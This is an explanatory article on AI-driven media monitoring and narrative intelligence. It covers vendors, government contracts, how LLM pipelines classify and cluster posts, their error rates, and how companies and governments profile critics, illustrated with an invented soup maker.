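# AI media monitoring and reputation management, and their influence on public debate

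## Media monitoring companies, their customers and what they sell

Media intelligence is the commercial collection and analysis of news, broadcasts and social media for a client. Companies buy it to learn what people say about their products, and governments, armies and police forces buy it to follow events, rumours and critics. Media intelligence overlaps with reputation management, which is paid work to change what people find, read or believe about a client. Some products do both, combining a program that finds damaging articles with a list of journalists to contact and a tool for publishing the client's reply.

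There is too much material for people to read, so software processes most of it. Much of this software now relies on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can classify, summarise and write it. The results affect how a company or ministry sees its public, including which complaints look like a trend and which critics look fake. The client then acts on these results, though not always openly.

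### From press clippings to narratives

Henry Romeike opened the first press-clipping bureau in London in 1881 and a New York office in 1884, according to Time's article *The Press* (about 1932). A clipping bureau read newspapers for a fee and sent each client every item that mentioned a chosen name or subject. The early customers were mostly socialites, politicians and stage performers, and the sales pitch appealed to vanity. Romeike began a letter to the poet Walt Whitman with "Your work is attracting considerable attention" and offered to send him the notices. Government departments and commissions also ordered clippings for statistical work, according to an old bureau's brochure in the Wilford Woodruff Papers.

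By the 1930s big business supplied about three quarters of the revenue. Time described about 60 women in the Romeike company's Manhattan loft scanning 1,900 daily and 5,000 weekly papers for 7,000 names and words, most of which they had memorised. Like search engines, they sometimes found the right word but the wrong subject. A client named Levy received dozens of clippings about a tax levy, and an olive growers' association got reports on the death of the actress Olive Thomas. Occasionally a client paid $5 a month for years and received nothing, content to know that the family was staying out of the papers.

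Social media expanded media intelligence to include social listening, which tracks what people post about a name, product or subject, whether or not a journalist picks it up. The client writes a query, a set of search words joined by AND, OR and NOT, and the software collects the posts that match. A client named Levy, for example, can use NOT to exclude posts containing the word "tax". *Social Media Monitoring Tools* (Grizāne, Isupova and Vorteil, 2022) compared eight such products for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Yearly prices ran from €840 for a basic plan to €100,000 or more for a personalised service.

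The newest type of product is narrative intelligence. In this trade, a narrative is a storyline or claim that many posts share, which the software tracks as a single object. Narrative intelligence products claim to show which narratives are spreading, who spreads them and what risk they pose to the client. Graphika, which sells narrative intelligence, compared it with social listening in *Narrative Intelligence vs. Social Listening* in November 2026. It wrote that social listening measures what people are talking about, while narrative intelligence adds how they interpret it, who shapes that interpretation and why it may matter. The distinction is partly marketing, since Graphika itself grants that many social listening tools already detect sudden spikes, rank influential authors and profile audiences.

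FIBEP, the industry's trade association, has followed the same path. It was founded in 1953, and its French name still refers to press-clipping bureaus. It grew from 18 members to more than 135 by 2018, according to pressrelations' *The Inside Story*. Its 2024 congress included a speaker from Cyabra, which sells software for detecting fake accounts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Clip News to host FIBEP World Media Intelligence Congress in Limassol* (2024).

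### Four kinds of product

Sellers and journalists use the same few words for products that do different things. Suppose a fire at a factory owned by Tarrow Foods, an invented company, injures several workers.

A subscriber to event alerts hears about the fire first. The software scans public sources for signs of a new event, such as several posts about smoke in the same street within a few minutes. It then sends a message to everyone who asked about that place or company. The subscriber learns that there is a fire, but little about what anyone thinks of Tarrow.

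Brand monitoring counts the posts and articles that mention a company by name, sorts them by tone and compares the totals with those of competitors. Brandwatch, Meltwater and Sprinklr all sell this service, and most people in the business mean this when they say "social listening".

Narrative intelligence software tracks claims. If hundreds of people write, in different words, that Tarrow had locked its fire doors, the software groups their posts together and follows the claim as it moves from one community to another. It also tries to estimate whether fake accounts are promoting the claim. Graphika and Blackbird.AI both sell this software, and Blackbird.AI ranks narratives by a risk score.

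Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from publicly available material, including social media posts, so in the broad sense the term covers everything described above. Products for investigating people are a narrower category. An investigator enters the name, phone number or photograph of the worker who filmed the locked doors, and the software looks for that worker's other accounts, contacts and whereabouts. These products affect individuals most directly, and a critic of the industry may be thinking of them when a seller is talking about brand monitoring.

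Companies combine these products freely. Meltwater, for example, partnered with Cyabra in a deal that joined brand monitoring with disinformation detection. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and it is safer to look at what the user enters and what the product returns.

### Customers and contracts

The largest recent contract is for event alerts. In August 2026 the US Defense Department awarded Dataminr a fixed-price contract worth $317,806,746 and committed $46.5 million of it immediately, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The work runs to June 2031, at about $66 million a year. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* that the Air Force received eight offers and expects use to spread across the department. The Air Force had asked for a commercial subscription that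 detects events as they develop and sends near-real-time alerts by email, web and mobile phone about the places and topics each user chooses. Dataminr says the newest version of its product can also look for corroborating reports automatically and predict the next few hours of an event from similar past events.

NATO bought a service closer to narrative intelligence. Cision (2026), which owns Brandwatch, announced in February that the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) had chosen a consortium of Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI to supply its Information Environment Assessment Capability. Brandwatch provides the social and news data. According to TechIntelPro's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI Consortium Selected by NATO* (2026), Blackbird.AI looks for harmful narratives, the people behind them and networks of automated accounts. Three smaller firms add search data and further analysis.

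The companies gave no price. The best guide is NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2024), which covers a data service under the same programme name. It estimates the cost at €11.667 million for 2026 to 2028. NCIA wanted access to social media, online press and web trends through contracts with data sellers, with scraping (automated copying of web pages) as a fallback. It also wanted software for grouping topics, judging tone, detecting manipulation and mapping who is connected to whom. Technical quality was to count for 80% of the decision and price for 20%. NCIA's *Notification of Procurement Opportunity* (2026) covers a separate data platform for the same analysts, estimated at roughly €5 million. That contract was due to be awarded on 30 November 2026.

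Most public contracts are far smaller. US Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean, bought an AI news monitoring service for $463,542, according to the contract record *News Monitoring Services*. Invest in Canada, a government agency that works to attract foreign investors, pays Brandwatch, which also sells to NATO, $22,279.63 for three years, according to the Government of Canada's *Contract Details*.

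Commercial customers bring in much more. WTOP's *Sprinklr* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $857.2 million in the year to January 2026, and Sprinklr (2026) counted 141 "$1 million customers". Only part of that revenue comes from monitoring, because Sprinklr also sells software for call centres and customer feedback, according to PPC Land's *Sprinklr closes fiscal 2026 with $857M revenue but growth is slowing* (2026). Cision claims more than 75,000 customers, including 84% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Meltwater claims 27,000 customers and says it analyses 1.3 billion pieces of content a day. Firms that specialise in detecting fakery can be much smaller. Cyabra (2025) reported revenue of $4.2 million for 2024, up from $1.9 million the year before. China has its own public opinion industry.

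### The cycle of work

Whatever the product, the work follows a cycle of six steps: collect, analyse, profile, test for fakery, respond and measure. Few clients go through every step, and a small marketing team may stop after the second. Tarrow Foods, an invented company, goes through all six in the example below, which uses invented figures. After the fire, a former worker posts that managers had locked the fire doors, a union branch shares the post, and within days people are urging each other to stop buying Tarrow soup.

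1. Collect. Tarrow's communications team sets a query for the company's name together with "boycott", "fire" or "doors", and excludes a river of the same name. A week's search yields 40,000 posts and 300 news articles, each with its author and time. Private messages stay out of view, and so does any platform that the seller has no access to.

2. Analyse. The software sorts the posts into narratives. Some 18,000 posts repeat the claim about locked doors, 9,000 say that Tarrow has stopped paying the injured workers, and 5,000 complain about food factories in general. The other 8,000 fit nowhere. The first narrative is doubling every day, so the software marks it as high risk and sends an alert.

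3. Profile. Tarrow gets a ranked list of the accounts that spread the claim furthest. The former worker, a local reporter and a union organiser are near the top, with notes on where they live, who follows them and what they have posted before. Up to this point Tarrow had a record of what people said. Now it also has a file on who said it.

4. Test for fakery. Each of the 10,000 accounts involved gets a bot score, a number that estimates how likely an account or post is to be automated, and 1,200 accounts score high. An analyst also looks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The scores can be wrong. Even a perfect count of bots would not settle whether the doors were locked.

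5. Respond. Tarrow can publish its safety inspections, apologise, or keep quiet. It can try counter-messaging, which is communication meant to weaken or replace a narrative the client opposes. It can tell reporters that bots are driving the boycott. It can also hire someone for astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support or anger from ordinary people.

6. Measure. Two weeks later the number of boycott posts has halved, and Tarrow's agency credits its own campaign. The news may simply have moved on. Post counts are also weak evidence of what shoppers think, and surveys or sales figures come closer. NATO buys that kind of evidence separately: under NCIA's *Information Environment Assessment Capability (IEAC) Audience Research* (2026), contractors will carry out audience research across all member nations.

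The results change the next query, and the work starts again.

### One product for marketers, soldiers and police

The same software can serve very different customers with only a change of query. A marketing team enters the name of a soup, an army enters the name of a military exercise, and a police unit enters the name of a square where people plan to march. Each time, the software collects the matching posts, counts them and ranks the accounts in the same way. Grizāne and colleagues found Brandwatch's image recognition most useful for spotting brand logos in photographs, and noted that it can also pick out soldiers, fighter aircraft and flags. They expected government users to ask who supports and spreads their messages and whether suspicious accounts are acting together, much as a brand manager would when defending a new advertisement.

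Customers differ in what they can do to the people who appear in the results. Tarrow can send an unhappy customer a voucher or, at worst, a lawyer's letter, whereas a police force can arrest someone. Sellers know this can hurt their image. In *Fort Meade's new contract monitoring Twitter*, Poulson describes how Dataminr drew criticism for selling real-time access to Twitter that helped police monitor civil rights protesters. The company then blocked searches for the word "protest" and was careful to call its product "alerting", never surveillance. Other sellers also have security customers. US immigration enforcement has bought software from Zignal Labs, and Cyabra lists corporations, governments and security agencies as its clients.

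All of these companies benefit when clients are worried, partly because of how they charge. Brandwatch's price rises with the number of queries a client runs at once, and other sellers charge by the number of topics or mentions, so clients who worry about more things buy more. Worried clients also pay for monitoring from outside the marketing budget. Blackbird.AI, for instance, advertises protection against "narrative-based disinformation attacks that cause financial, operational, reputational, and physical harm", a pitch aimed as much at heads of security and boards as at brand managers.

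The seller also usually grades the threat it is paid to find. A Romeike client who doubted the service could check it by buying a newspaper. Tarrow has no comparable way to check a risk score built from 40,000 posts, and it may never learn that it spent money on a false alarm. This doesn't show that any particular seller exaggerates. Companies and governments do face real campaigns, and a client who gets too many useless alerts can cancel the subscription. But a seller is likely to lose the account if it misses a campaign, and will often lose nothing if its software marks a harmless complaint as a threat.

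## How posts and articles are turned into narrative alerts

Before Tarrow Foods, the invented soup maker, got its alert about the locked fire doors, the software had collected posts, discarded some, labelled and grouped the rest, and compared the total with that of an ordinary day. A mistake at any of these stages carries through to the alert, and a busy client may never check how it was produced.

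### What the seller can collect

The fullest source is a licensed feed, through which a platform or publisher sends the seller new items as they appear, for a fee. A feed of every public post on a platform is called a firehose. In its offer to UK public bodies, Cision says Brandwatch has the firehoses of X, Reddit, Tumblr and Bluesky, takes in half a billion new posts a day and keeps more than 1.3 trillion in its archive.

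Other sellers use a platform's application programming interface (API), through which a program requests posts that match a search. Many also scrape public web pages. Cision runs its own scraping programs and promises to add any website within 72 hours of a client's request. Data brokers collect posts in the same ways and resell them, which saves the monitoring company work but makes it harder to tell how complete the material is.

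Platforms have made collection harder and more expensive. In 2022, Grizāne and colleagues described Twitter data as relatively easy to obtain, while Meta released only public Facebook pages and commercial Instagram pages to monitoring tools. X, formerly Twitter, later sold access in flat plans at $200 and $5,000, then switched to charging by use, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). X caps pay-per-use customers at 2 million posts a month (*Usage and Billing*). Brandwatch takes in that many posts across all its sources in about six minutes. Data365's *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* gives the standard price as $0.005 a post, so a customer who reached the cap would pay $10,000. X offers the firehose, its full stream of posts, only under a negotiated contract (*Enterprise API pricing and custom plans*).

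Sellers rarely publish how much they miss, but an audit of researchers' access to platform data gives some idea. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran test accounts on Instagram before the 2024 US election and on TikTok before the 2025 German one. They recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, then searched for them through the platforms' research interfaces. They retrieved about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Much of the Instagram gap came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts. The interfaces returned no Stories or livestreams.

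Posts also disappear, and 23% of the TikTok posts were gone within weeks. Only 54% of the political ones were still online, compared with 79% of the others. These figures don't apply directly to commercial feeds, which run under different contracts. What a feed retains depends largely on when the seller copies each post. Grizāne and colleagues found that some sellers store posts on arrival and can show them even after deletion, while others fetch old posts on request and may get an incomplete set. The European Commission has fined X €120 million for giving researchers too little access, and has reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

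### Queries, duplicates and languages

The client's query determines which of the available posts are included. A narrow query misses relevant posts that later steps can't recover, while a broad one brings in posts about other subjects. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) took the broad approach, running 39 queries and then using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check whether each post concerned relations between the two countries. The model rejected 27% of the posts, because words such as "ceasefire" and "nuclear" also matched threads about other countries.

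Filtering for relevance doesn't remove every off-topic post. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected Reddit posts about data centres and filtered out irrelevant ones. One of the phrases most typical of their oldest material was still "dc travel", which probably came from people visiting Washington, D.C.

The wording of a query can also bias results toward one side of a dispute. "Operation Sindoor" is India's name for its strikes of May 2025, and Pakistan's government and press use other terms. Khare and colleagues repeated part of their search with the Pakistani names and found that this didn't change which communities they should study. A ministry that writes a query in its own vocabulary may not think to test other terms.

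Next the software removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but someone has to decide how to count near copies. If 60 local papers print the same agency report under different headlines, the software can count 60 articles, to measure how many editors used the report, or one, to measure how many reporters wrote about the subject. Either count is reasonable as long as the client knows which one is being used.

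Language detection happens at about the same point. According to Cision, Brandwatch can search in more than 180 languages but finds topics and sentiment automatically in only 26. Khare and colleagues didn't filter by language because standard detectors fail on posts that combine English with Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters. An English-only filter would have removed 4.9% of comments from the India-aligned communities and 0.2% from the general-audience ones. They did drop comments of fewer than three words, about 6% of the total. They acknowledged that this loses short slogans, and in Tarrow's data the same rule would delete "Boycott Tarrow".

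### Tone and stance

The software then labels the remaining posts and articles by sentiment and stance. Sentiment is the tone of the text, which can be positive, negative or neutral. Stance is the author's position for or against a particular target. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

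Both kinds of mismatch would turn up in Tarrow's results. A dashboard that shows only sentiment would count "Disgusting how people are trashing Tarrow over a rumour" as criticism of the company because the tone is negative, even though its author is defending Tarrow. It would also count the cheerful "Lovely to see the soup shelf still full tonight" as praise, though its author supports the boycott.

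Stance is closer to what most clients want to know, but someone has to write the rules for classifying it. In the data-centre study, a post counted as "against" if it raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health, or if it passed on news of a town rejecting a data centre, whatever the poster thought of the decision. Under similar rules, a local paper's plain report of the Tarrow boycott would count as opposition to Tarrow.

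### How well language models read posts

Cision tells UK buyers to expect accuracy of 60 to 75% for most sentiment queries in supported languages. At 70% accuracy, 12,000 of Tarrow's 40,000 posts would have the wrong label.

People disagree about these labels too. Khare and colleagues had two coders label each comment in their samples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They then compared GPT-5.2's labels with those both coders had agreed on.

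| What was labelled | Agreement between two people | GPT-5.2 against labels both people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Stance toward India | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Stance toward Pakistan | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Narrative frame (security, humanitarian and so on) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Type of content (opinion, question, satire, factual claim) | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The last column makes the model look better than it is, since comments that two people read the same way are the easy ones. GPT-5.2 still did well on tone and stance, but it did badly at telling factual claims from opinions, finding only 1 of the 14 factual claims in the sample. That is a serious weakness for a product meant to track claims. Tarrow needs to know whether people are angry about the fire or are claiming that someone locked the doors.

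Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared newer models on 3,006 English items and 2,584 Chinese conversations in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*. GPT-5.6 labelled 78.5% of the English items and 74.7% of the Chinese ones correctly, compared with 74.8% and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. Both ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they can probably do better. On the Chinese set, GPT-5.6 confused support with opposition only 35 times. Nearly all its other errors were about whether the speaker was taking a side, which matters to a client who wants to count critics.

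Cheaper models came close to more expensive ones on single English texts but fell behind on conversations, where a reply such as "exactly" can't be understood without the post before it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Claude Sonnet 5 on the English items but got only 58.3% of the Chinese ones right. The English test cost $3.90 with GPT-5.6 and $0.21 with DeepSeek. At those rates, labelling Tarrow's 40,000 posts would cost about $52 or $3, a trivial difference. Labelling half a billion posts a day would cost roughly $650,000 or $35,000 daily, which gives a seller good reason to use the cheaper model on most of its material.

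Sarcasm, unnamed targets and a tone that runs against the stance make the task harder, and *SICI* (2026) uses all three to grade how difficult a post is. Dialect makes it harder too. In *The Register Gap*, Achi (2026) gives the Nigerian Pidgin phrase "You don try well well", which is warm praise at a graduation but bitter sarcasm when said to a mechanic who has returned a faulty car for the third time. On Achi's composite score for reading such remarks, GPT-5 got 68 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65, both below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 73. Flash correctly rated a joke that named a known protest junction as high risk, but took it for a warning when it was a call to gather. The test had only 30 items, which Achi wrote and labelled for a media intelligence product, so the ranking of the models is weak evidence. The examples do show what a sentiment label leaves out.

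AI models perform worse in smaller languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it tested did better in English than its average across African languages, with Wolof and Yoruba among the weakest. In *StanceEval 2026* (2026), the best baseline models identified stance with about 70% accuracy, and two of them, JAIS and MARBERT, were built for Arabic. Grizāne and colleagues noted that some sellers translate smaller languages into English before analysing the text, which can lose the local meaning. Khare and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in GPT-5.2, which agreed more often with a coder who relied on Google translations than with coders who read Hindi and Urdu.

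### Grouping posts into narratives

To find posts that make the same point in different words, the software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Common models produce 384 or 768 numbers per post. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

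The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, so that only direction affects the score. In an example with two numbers per list, A = (3, 4) stands for "they locked the fire doors", B = (4, 3) for "workers couldn't get out, exits were shut" and C = (4, −3) for "this soup is too salty". Each has a length of 5. A and B score 24/25, or 0.96, while A and C score 0. Real embeddings separate meanings less cleanly. The denial "Tarrow never locked the doors" shares its subject and most of its words with the accusation, so their embeddings are often very close.

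A clustering algorithm then finds crowded regions among the embeddings and treats each one as a group. In *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments*, Farr, Prochaska and colleagues (2026) followed 9,914 posts on X about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. They clustered the posts in twelve-hour windows that moved forward four hours at a time. If the centres of a cluster and an earlier one had a similarity above 0.85, the system treated both as the same narrative. GPT-4.1-mini summarised and labelled each cluster using up to 20 posts from near its centre. Half the narratives lasted eight hours or less, and the longest lasted 88 hours.

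People checked 1,033 of the clustered posts and found that 91% were in a fitting group. That figure excludes the posts the algorithm had set aside as noise, on average 49% of those in a window. The team had also collected only posts with at least 50 reposts. The system therefore worked well at grouping the clearer half of already popular posts, which is easier than spotting a rumour early.

The number of narratives reported to a client depends on the choice of clustering algorithm as well as on what people are publishing. *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (Vykhopen, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares three algorithms on one day of Ukrainian news, Telegram posts and comments, using the same embeddings and labelling model for each. The algorithms produced 118, 58 and 53 candidate narratives, of which human reviewers accepted 78%, 81% and 84% respectively.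 The first algorithm may have split single stories into several, and the third may have merged separate ones.

Some tools let the user set how many narratives to look for. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (2025) describes one in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters and a language model returns the two dominant narratives in each. With ten clusters, the tool looks for up to twenty narratives, regardless of how many are actually circulating.

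### Bursts, communities and reach

An alert usually depends on speed. The software compares the current number of posts with the normal number and asks how unusual the difference is:

z = (current count − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies from hour to hour. Suppose posts about Tarrow average 400 an hour with a standard deviation of 50, and 700 arrive in the latest hour. Then z = (700 − 400) / 50 = 6. If hourly counts followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce a value that high about once in a billion hours. Real post counts reach large values much more often because people react to each other. A client that checks 500 narratives every hour and sets the alarm at z = 3 would get about 16 false alarms a day even if the counts followed perfect bell curves.

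The formula also gives the same score to 300 new complaints as to 300 reposts of one popular video. Suppose 290 of the 700 posts are reposts of the clip that the former worker filmed. Without them the count is 410 and z is 0.2. (A fair comparison would also remove reposts from the ordinary hours, which would lower the mean.) Unless the accounts are automated, the reposts still matter, because someone chose to share the video each time. But they call for a different response from hundreds of separate reports of locked doors.

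Changes in the data can have similar effects. According to Data365, X removed reposts from keyword search in May 2026, so a tool that relied on that search would have shown a drop in conversation that month even if people were posting as much as before. Brandwatch compares each point with the median, the middle value of the series. Past spikes distort the median less than they distort the mean.

The next step is to see who is passing the story on. The software draws a network in which each account is a point and each repost or reply is a link, then looks for communities, meaning groups with more links among themselves than chance would produce. One common method estimates the chance level by multiplying two accounts' numbers of links and dividing by twice the total in the network. For accounts with 20 and 30 links in a network of 1,000, that gives 0.3, so even a single link between them is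 more than expected. The method puts accounts together when such surpluses pile up. (Looking for hidden coordination takes further tests.)

Graphika's *What Is Narrative Intelligence?* argues that this context separates cases that look alike on a volume chart, such as criticism that stays within one online community and criticism that has begun to reach customers and journalists. The argument is sound, but a community's label is weak evidence of the views in any single post. For example, Khare and colleagues class r/india as India-aligned, but during the fighting in May 2025 a user there demanded to know, in a well-received comment, why the Indian government hadn't evacuated villagers.

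Finally, the alert may give a "potential reach". This is usually the sum of the audiences of everyone who posted, and Grizāne and colleagues found it popular largely because it is easy to calculate. If three accounts with 100,000 followers each share the Tarrow video, the potential reach is 300,000, even if the accounts share most of their followers and few of them were online. The Reddit forum r/worldnews has 44 million subscribers. A comment there celebrating the India-Pakistan ceasefire got a very high score of 1,151 (upvotes minus downvotes). More people than that will have read it, but surely far fewer than 44 million.

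Follower counts can also understate reach, because platforms recommend posts from accounts that people don't follow. Nearly half the Instagram posts shown to Bekavac and Mayer's test account came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. View counts are better evidence of reach where a platform supplies them.

### Why post volume is not public opinion

A poll tries to give every member of a population a known chance of being asked, but posts come from people who chose to write, and a few of them write a great deal. Grizāne and colleagues describe a disinformation campaign about clashes between Hindus and Muslims in Assam, India, in which one person sent 20,000 messages.

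In the data-centre study, the ratio of opposition to support depends heavily on whether posts or comments are counted. Of 798 Reddit posts, 31% opposed data centres, 12% supported them and 57% took no stance, which gives about 2.6 opposing posts for each supportive one. Counting comments raises the ratio to 8.5, because the opposing posts drew 43,946 comments and the supportive ones 5,154. But Koyama and colleagues gave each comment the stance of the post above it, so a comment defending data centres under a critical post was counted as critical. The supportive label was also unreliable. The model had labelled 96 posts as supportive, but the team kept only 12 when they read them for themes, partly because some of the others were mislabelled.

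Surveys give a different picture, and their results vary. Koyama and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center poll in which 39% of Americans thought data centres harm the environment, 4% thought they help it, and more than half held neither view. They also cite a survey by Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres, in which 45% expected data centres to have a positive effect on their community and 19% expected a negative one. Surveys can also mislead, but readers can at least check who was asked and what the question was.

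A single total hides differences between platforms and communities. Reddit marks comments that draw many upvotes and many downvotes. In discussions of the India-Pakistan crises, 11.7% of comments in general-audience communities carried this mark, compared with 4.7% in India-aligned ones, so the subject appeared more contested in the general-audience communities. India-aligned communities also supplied about 60% of all the comments, so an overall average would mostly reflect them. Commercial totals are similarly weighted toward platforms that sell their data, and they cover X and Reddit more completely than Facebook.

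What the total means depends on the search query. Nearly all the results Tarrow received were about problems because it had searched for words associated with problems. The search would have missed a customer who praised the soup that week.

### Who names the narrative

A client seldom reads 18,000 posts, and instead reads the name a language model gave them, though several names may fit. *MMMMM* (2026), which studies misinformation, sends the 20 posts nearest the centre of each cluster to a model with instructions to name the "underlying narrative" and not just the topic. This gives a more useful label than "fire, doors, Tarrow", but the model has to infer what people really mean, and human readers often disagree about that. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) reports that, in one standard set of test articles, annotators' agreement was only 0.449 on the main narrative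 and 0.388 on the finer sub-narratives, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A label can also cover a lot of unrelated material. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) notes that a single cluster may contain eyewitness reports, advice, emotional reactions and media commentary. *CART* (2026) grouped texts about the Tempi train crash in Greece and used a language model to give the clusters titles such as "Government Accountability and Distrust" and "Cover-up and Accountability Investigations". In the most focused cluster, 95% of the paragraphs contained a narrative, compared with only 18% and 8% in the two broadest. A ministry that judged a threat by the size of either of those two would mostly be counting paragraphs without a narrative.

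What counts as a threat can depend on the client's priorities. PeakMetrics' *AI Narrative Intelligence in a Manipulated Information Environment* offers public bodies analytics built around their own missions and "stakeholder priorities", with which they can "assess perceptions or risk". A warning system that ignored customers' concerns would be of little use to them, but one built around those concerns can give a true complaint and a false rumour the same score if they would do the client equal harm.

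The same cluster of posts, Tarrow's largest, could reasonably be called "Fire doors allegedly locked", "Workers demand safety inquiry" or "Boycott campaign against Tarrow". An alert with the first name would probably go to the safety manager, who can find out whether the doors were locked. An alert with the third would go to communications or security, who are more likely to start by asking who is behind the campaign.

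## How companies and governments profile their critics

To find out who is behind the boycott, Tarrow's security team can start with the account names on the posts. With some products, the client can get from a claim to the people making it in a few clicks, while others require a separate investigation. Either way, the client can learn things that no single post revealed.

### From a public post to a file

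The first step is to rank the people who post. Suppose a retired teacher posts about the locked doors 300 times and gets 50 reposts in all. The former worker posts one video and gets 6,000. A local reporter gets 40, but two come from national newspapers. Ranking by number of posts puts the teacher first, while ranking by reposts puts the worker first. A method that gives extra weight to reposts from widely reposted accounts may favour the reporter. Ranking people means judging how much they matter to the client, and whom the client looks at next depends on the measure used.

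Linking then ties an account to a real name and to the person's other accounts. Software compares usernames, photographs, contact details, friends and writing habits. Sometimes elimination is enough. If the worker posted anonymously but mentioned the night shift, the packing line and 19 years at the plant, Tarrow might use its personnel records to narrow 600 employees to 40, then to 8, then to 1, even though each clue was harmless alone. Links can also be wrong. If software attaches the wrong account in 2% of cases, about 10 files in a set of 500 will contain a stranger's posts, and a reader won't know which ones.

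Some people attach a location to their posts. When they don't, software can estimate one from place names, street signs in photographs, their friends' locations and when they post. A month of posts may suggest where someone lives and works, but the estimate can be wrong if, for example, the person constantly writes about a home town they left years ago.

An influence score sums up a critic in a single number. Suppose Tarrow's agency gives each critic up to 10 points each for audience, credibility with journalists and hostility to the company. The union organiser gets 4 + 7 + 9 = 20. A food blogger with a huge following who once complained about the salt gets 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. The two critics have the same score even though they want very different things from Tarrow.

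Finally, the client stores the results. A worker can delete a video, but the monitoring company may have kept a copy. A manager who opens the file three years later may see a name, a town and "hostility: 9" without the post on which the score was based. Such files can also help a covert campaign choose its targets. The Chinese company GoLaxy kept files on politicians.

### What a police buyer asks for

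Buyers sometimes have to describe monitoring software more specifically than sellers' brochures do. In September 2022 the Pentagon Force Protection Agency, the police force that guards the Pentagon, ordered software for five analysts, according to its *Social Media Investigative Software*. The agency wanted 25 to 50 sources of data, including Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, with translation from more than 100 languages. It also wanted geolocation, bulk searches, charts of sentiment, and 1,000 to 2,000 searches of public records. The software had to help analysts "quickly identify and locate individuals who may pose a threat".

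The purpose was to give early warning of threats to senior officials and to the Pentagon building. That is a good reason to identify someone, but sentiment is a weak way of choosing whom to identify, since most people who write angrily about the Pentagon will never threaten anyone.

The document is much less specific about accuracy. The agency required 100% quality on every performance standard in a table, but the table lists only the licences and training to be supplied. The entry under "Performance Standards" is "N/A". The agency therefore asked for software that could "accurately identify" threats without setting a test of accuracy, such as a limit on how many harmless people the software could flag for each real threat. The only line on privacy is "Privacy compliance and auditing".

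Emails released with the contract show the agency's staff arranging the purchase with Babel Street, a company that sells this kind of search software. In August they asked the company for a "sole source" letter, which suppliers usually use to argue that nobody else can do the job. The agency invited offers on 16 September and signed on the 30th. The price and the supplier's name are hidden in the released contract. If the agency took up every option, the contract would run until September 2027.

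### Britain's disinformation units

The British government began by monitoring narratives and ended up naming critics in its reports. It had real reasons to start monitoring. The *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (2021), by DCMS, the ministry then responsible for digital policy, cites Russian disinformation after the Salisbury poisonings and false stories about 5G that led to criminal damage. Facebook and Twitter had announced the removal of 147 influence operations between 2018 and 2020. The ministry sought approval to spend £8.4 million on improving data sharing and analysis across government.

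The business case defines disinformation as false or manipulated information spread deliberately to deceive, and misinformation as false information spread inadvertently, so an honest objection to a government policy fits neither definition.

The UK government adapted its Counter Disinformation Unit for the pandemic in March 2020. The unit hired Logically, a company that uses AI and human fact-checkers to find harmful content, under contracts worth more than £1 million. In evidence to MPs in May 2024, Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, described how Logically trawled political speech online and passed items to the unit. Reports containing criticism of the government and individual ministers then circulated among officials.

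Much of what is publicly known about how the government profiles its critics comes from people who used their legal right to ask what data it held on them. Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) gives several examples from reports by the unit or its contractors. Mark Johnson, who worked for Big Brother Watch, had tweeted a link to a petition against vaccine passports on the House of Commons website. The tweet went into a "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report", even though parliamentary officials check such petitions before publishing them. Another report identified Alex de Figueiredo, the statistics lead at a research project that studies vaccine scepticism, as a potential source of misinformation because he had questioned whether all children needed a Covid vaccine. A third covered Julia Hartley-Brewer's radio interview with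 a woman who had suffered during lockdown.

Other units logged critics. According to Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth*, the Green MP Caroline Lucas appeared in an "Election Disinformation Report" for calling Boris Johnson a liar. The Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit tracked the Conservative MP David Davis, the Oxford professor Carl Heneghan and the columnist Peter Hitchens. Soldiers in the Army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, collected British citizens' tweets about Covid and passed them to central government. The Law Gazette reported that Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, also had posts flagged.

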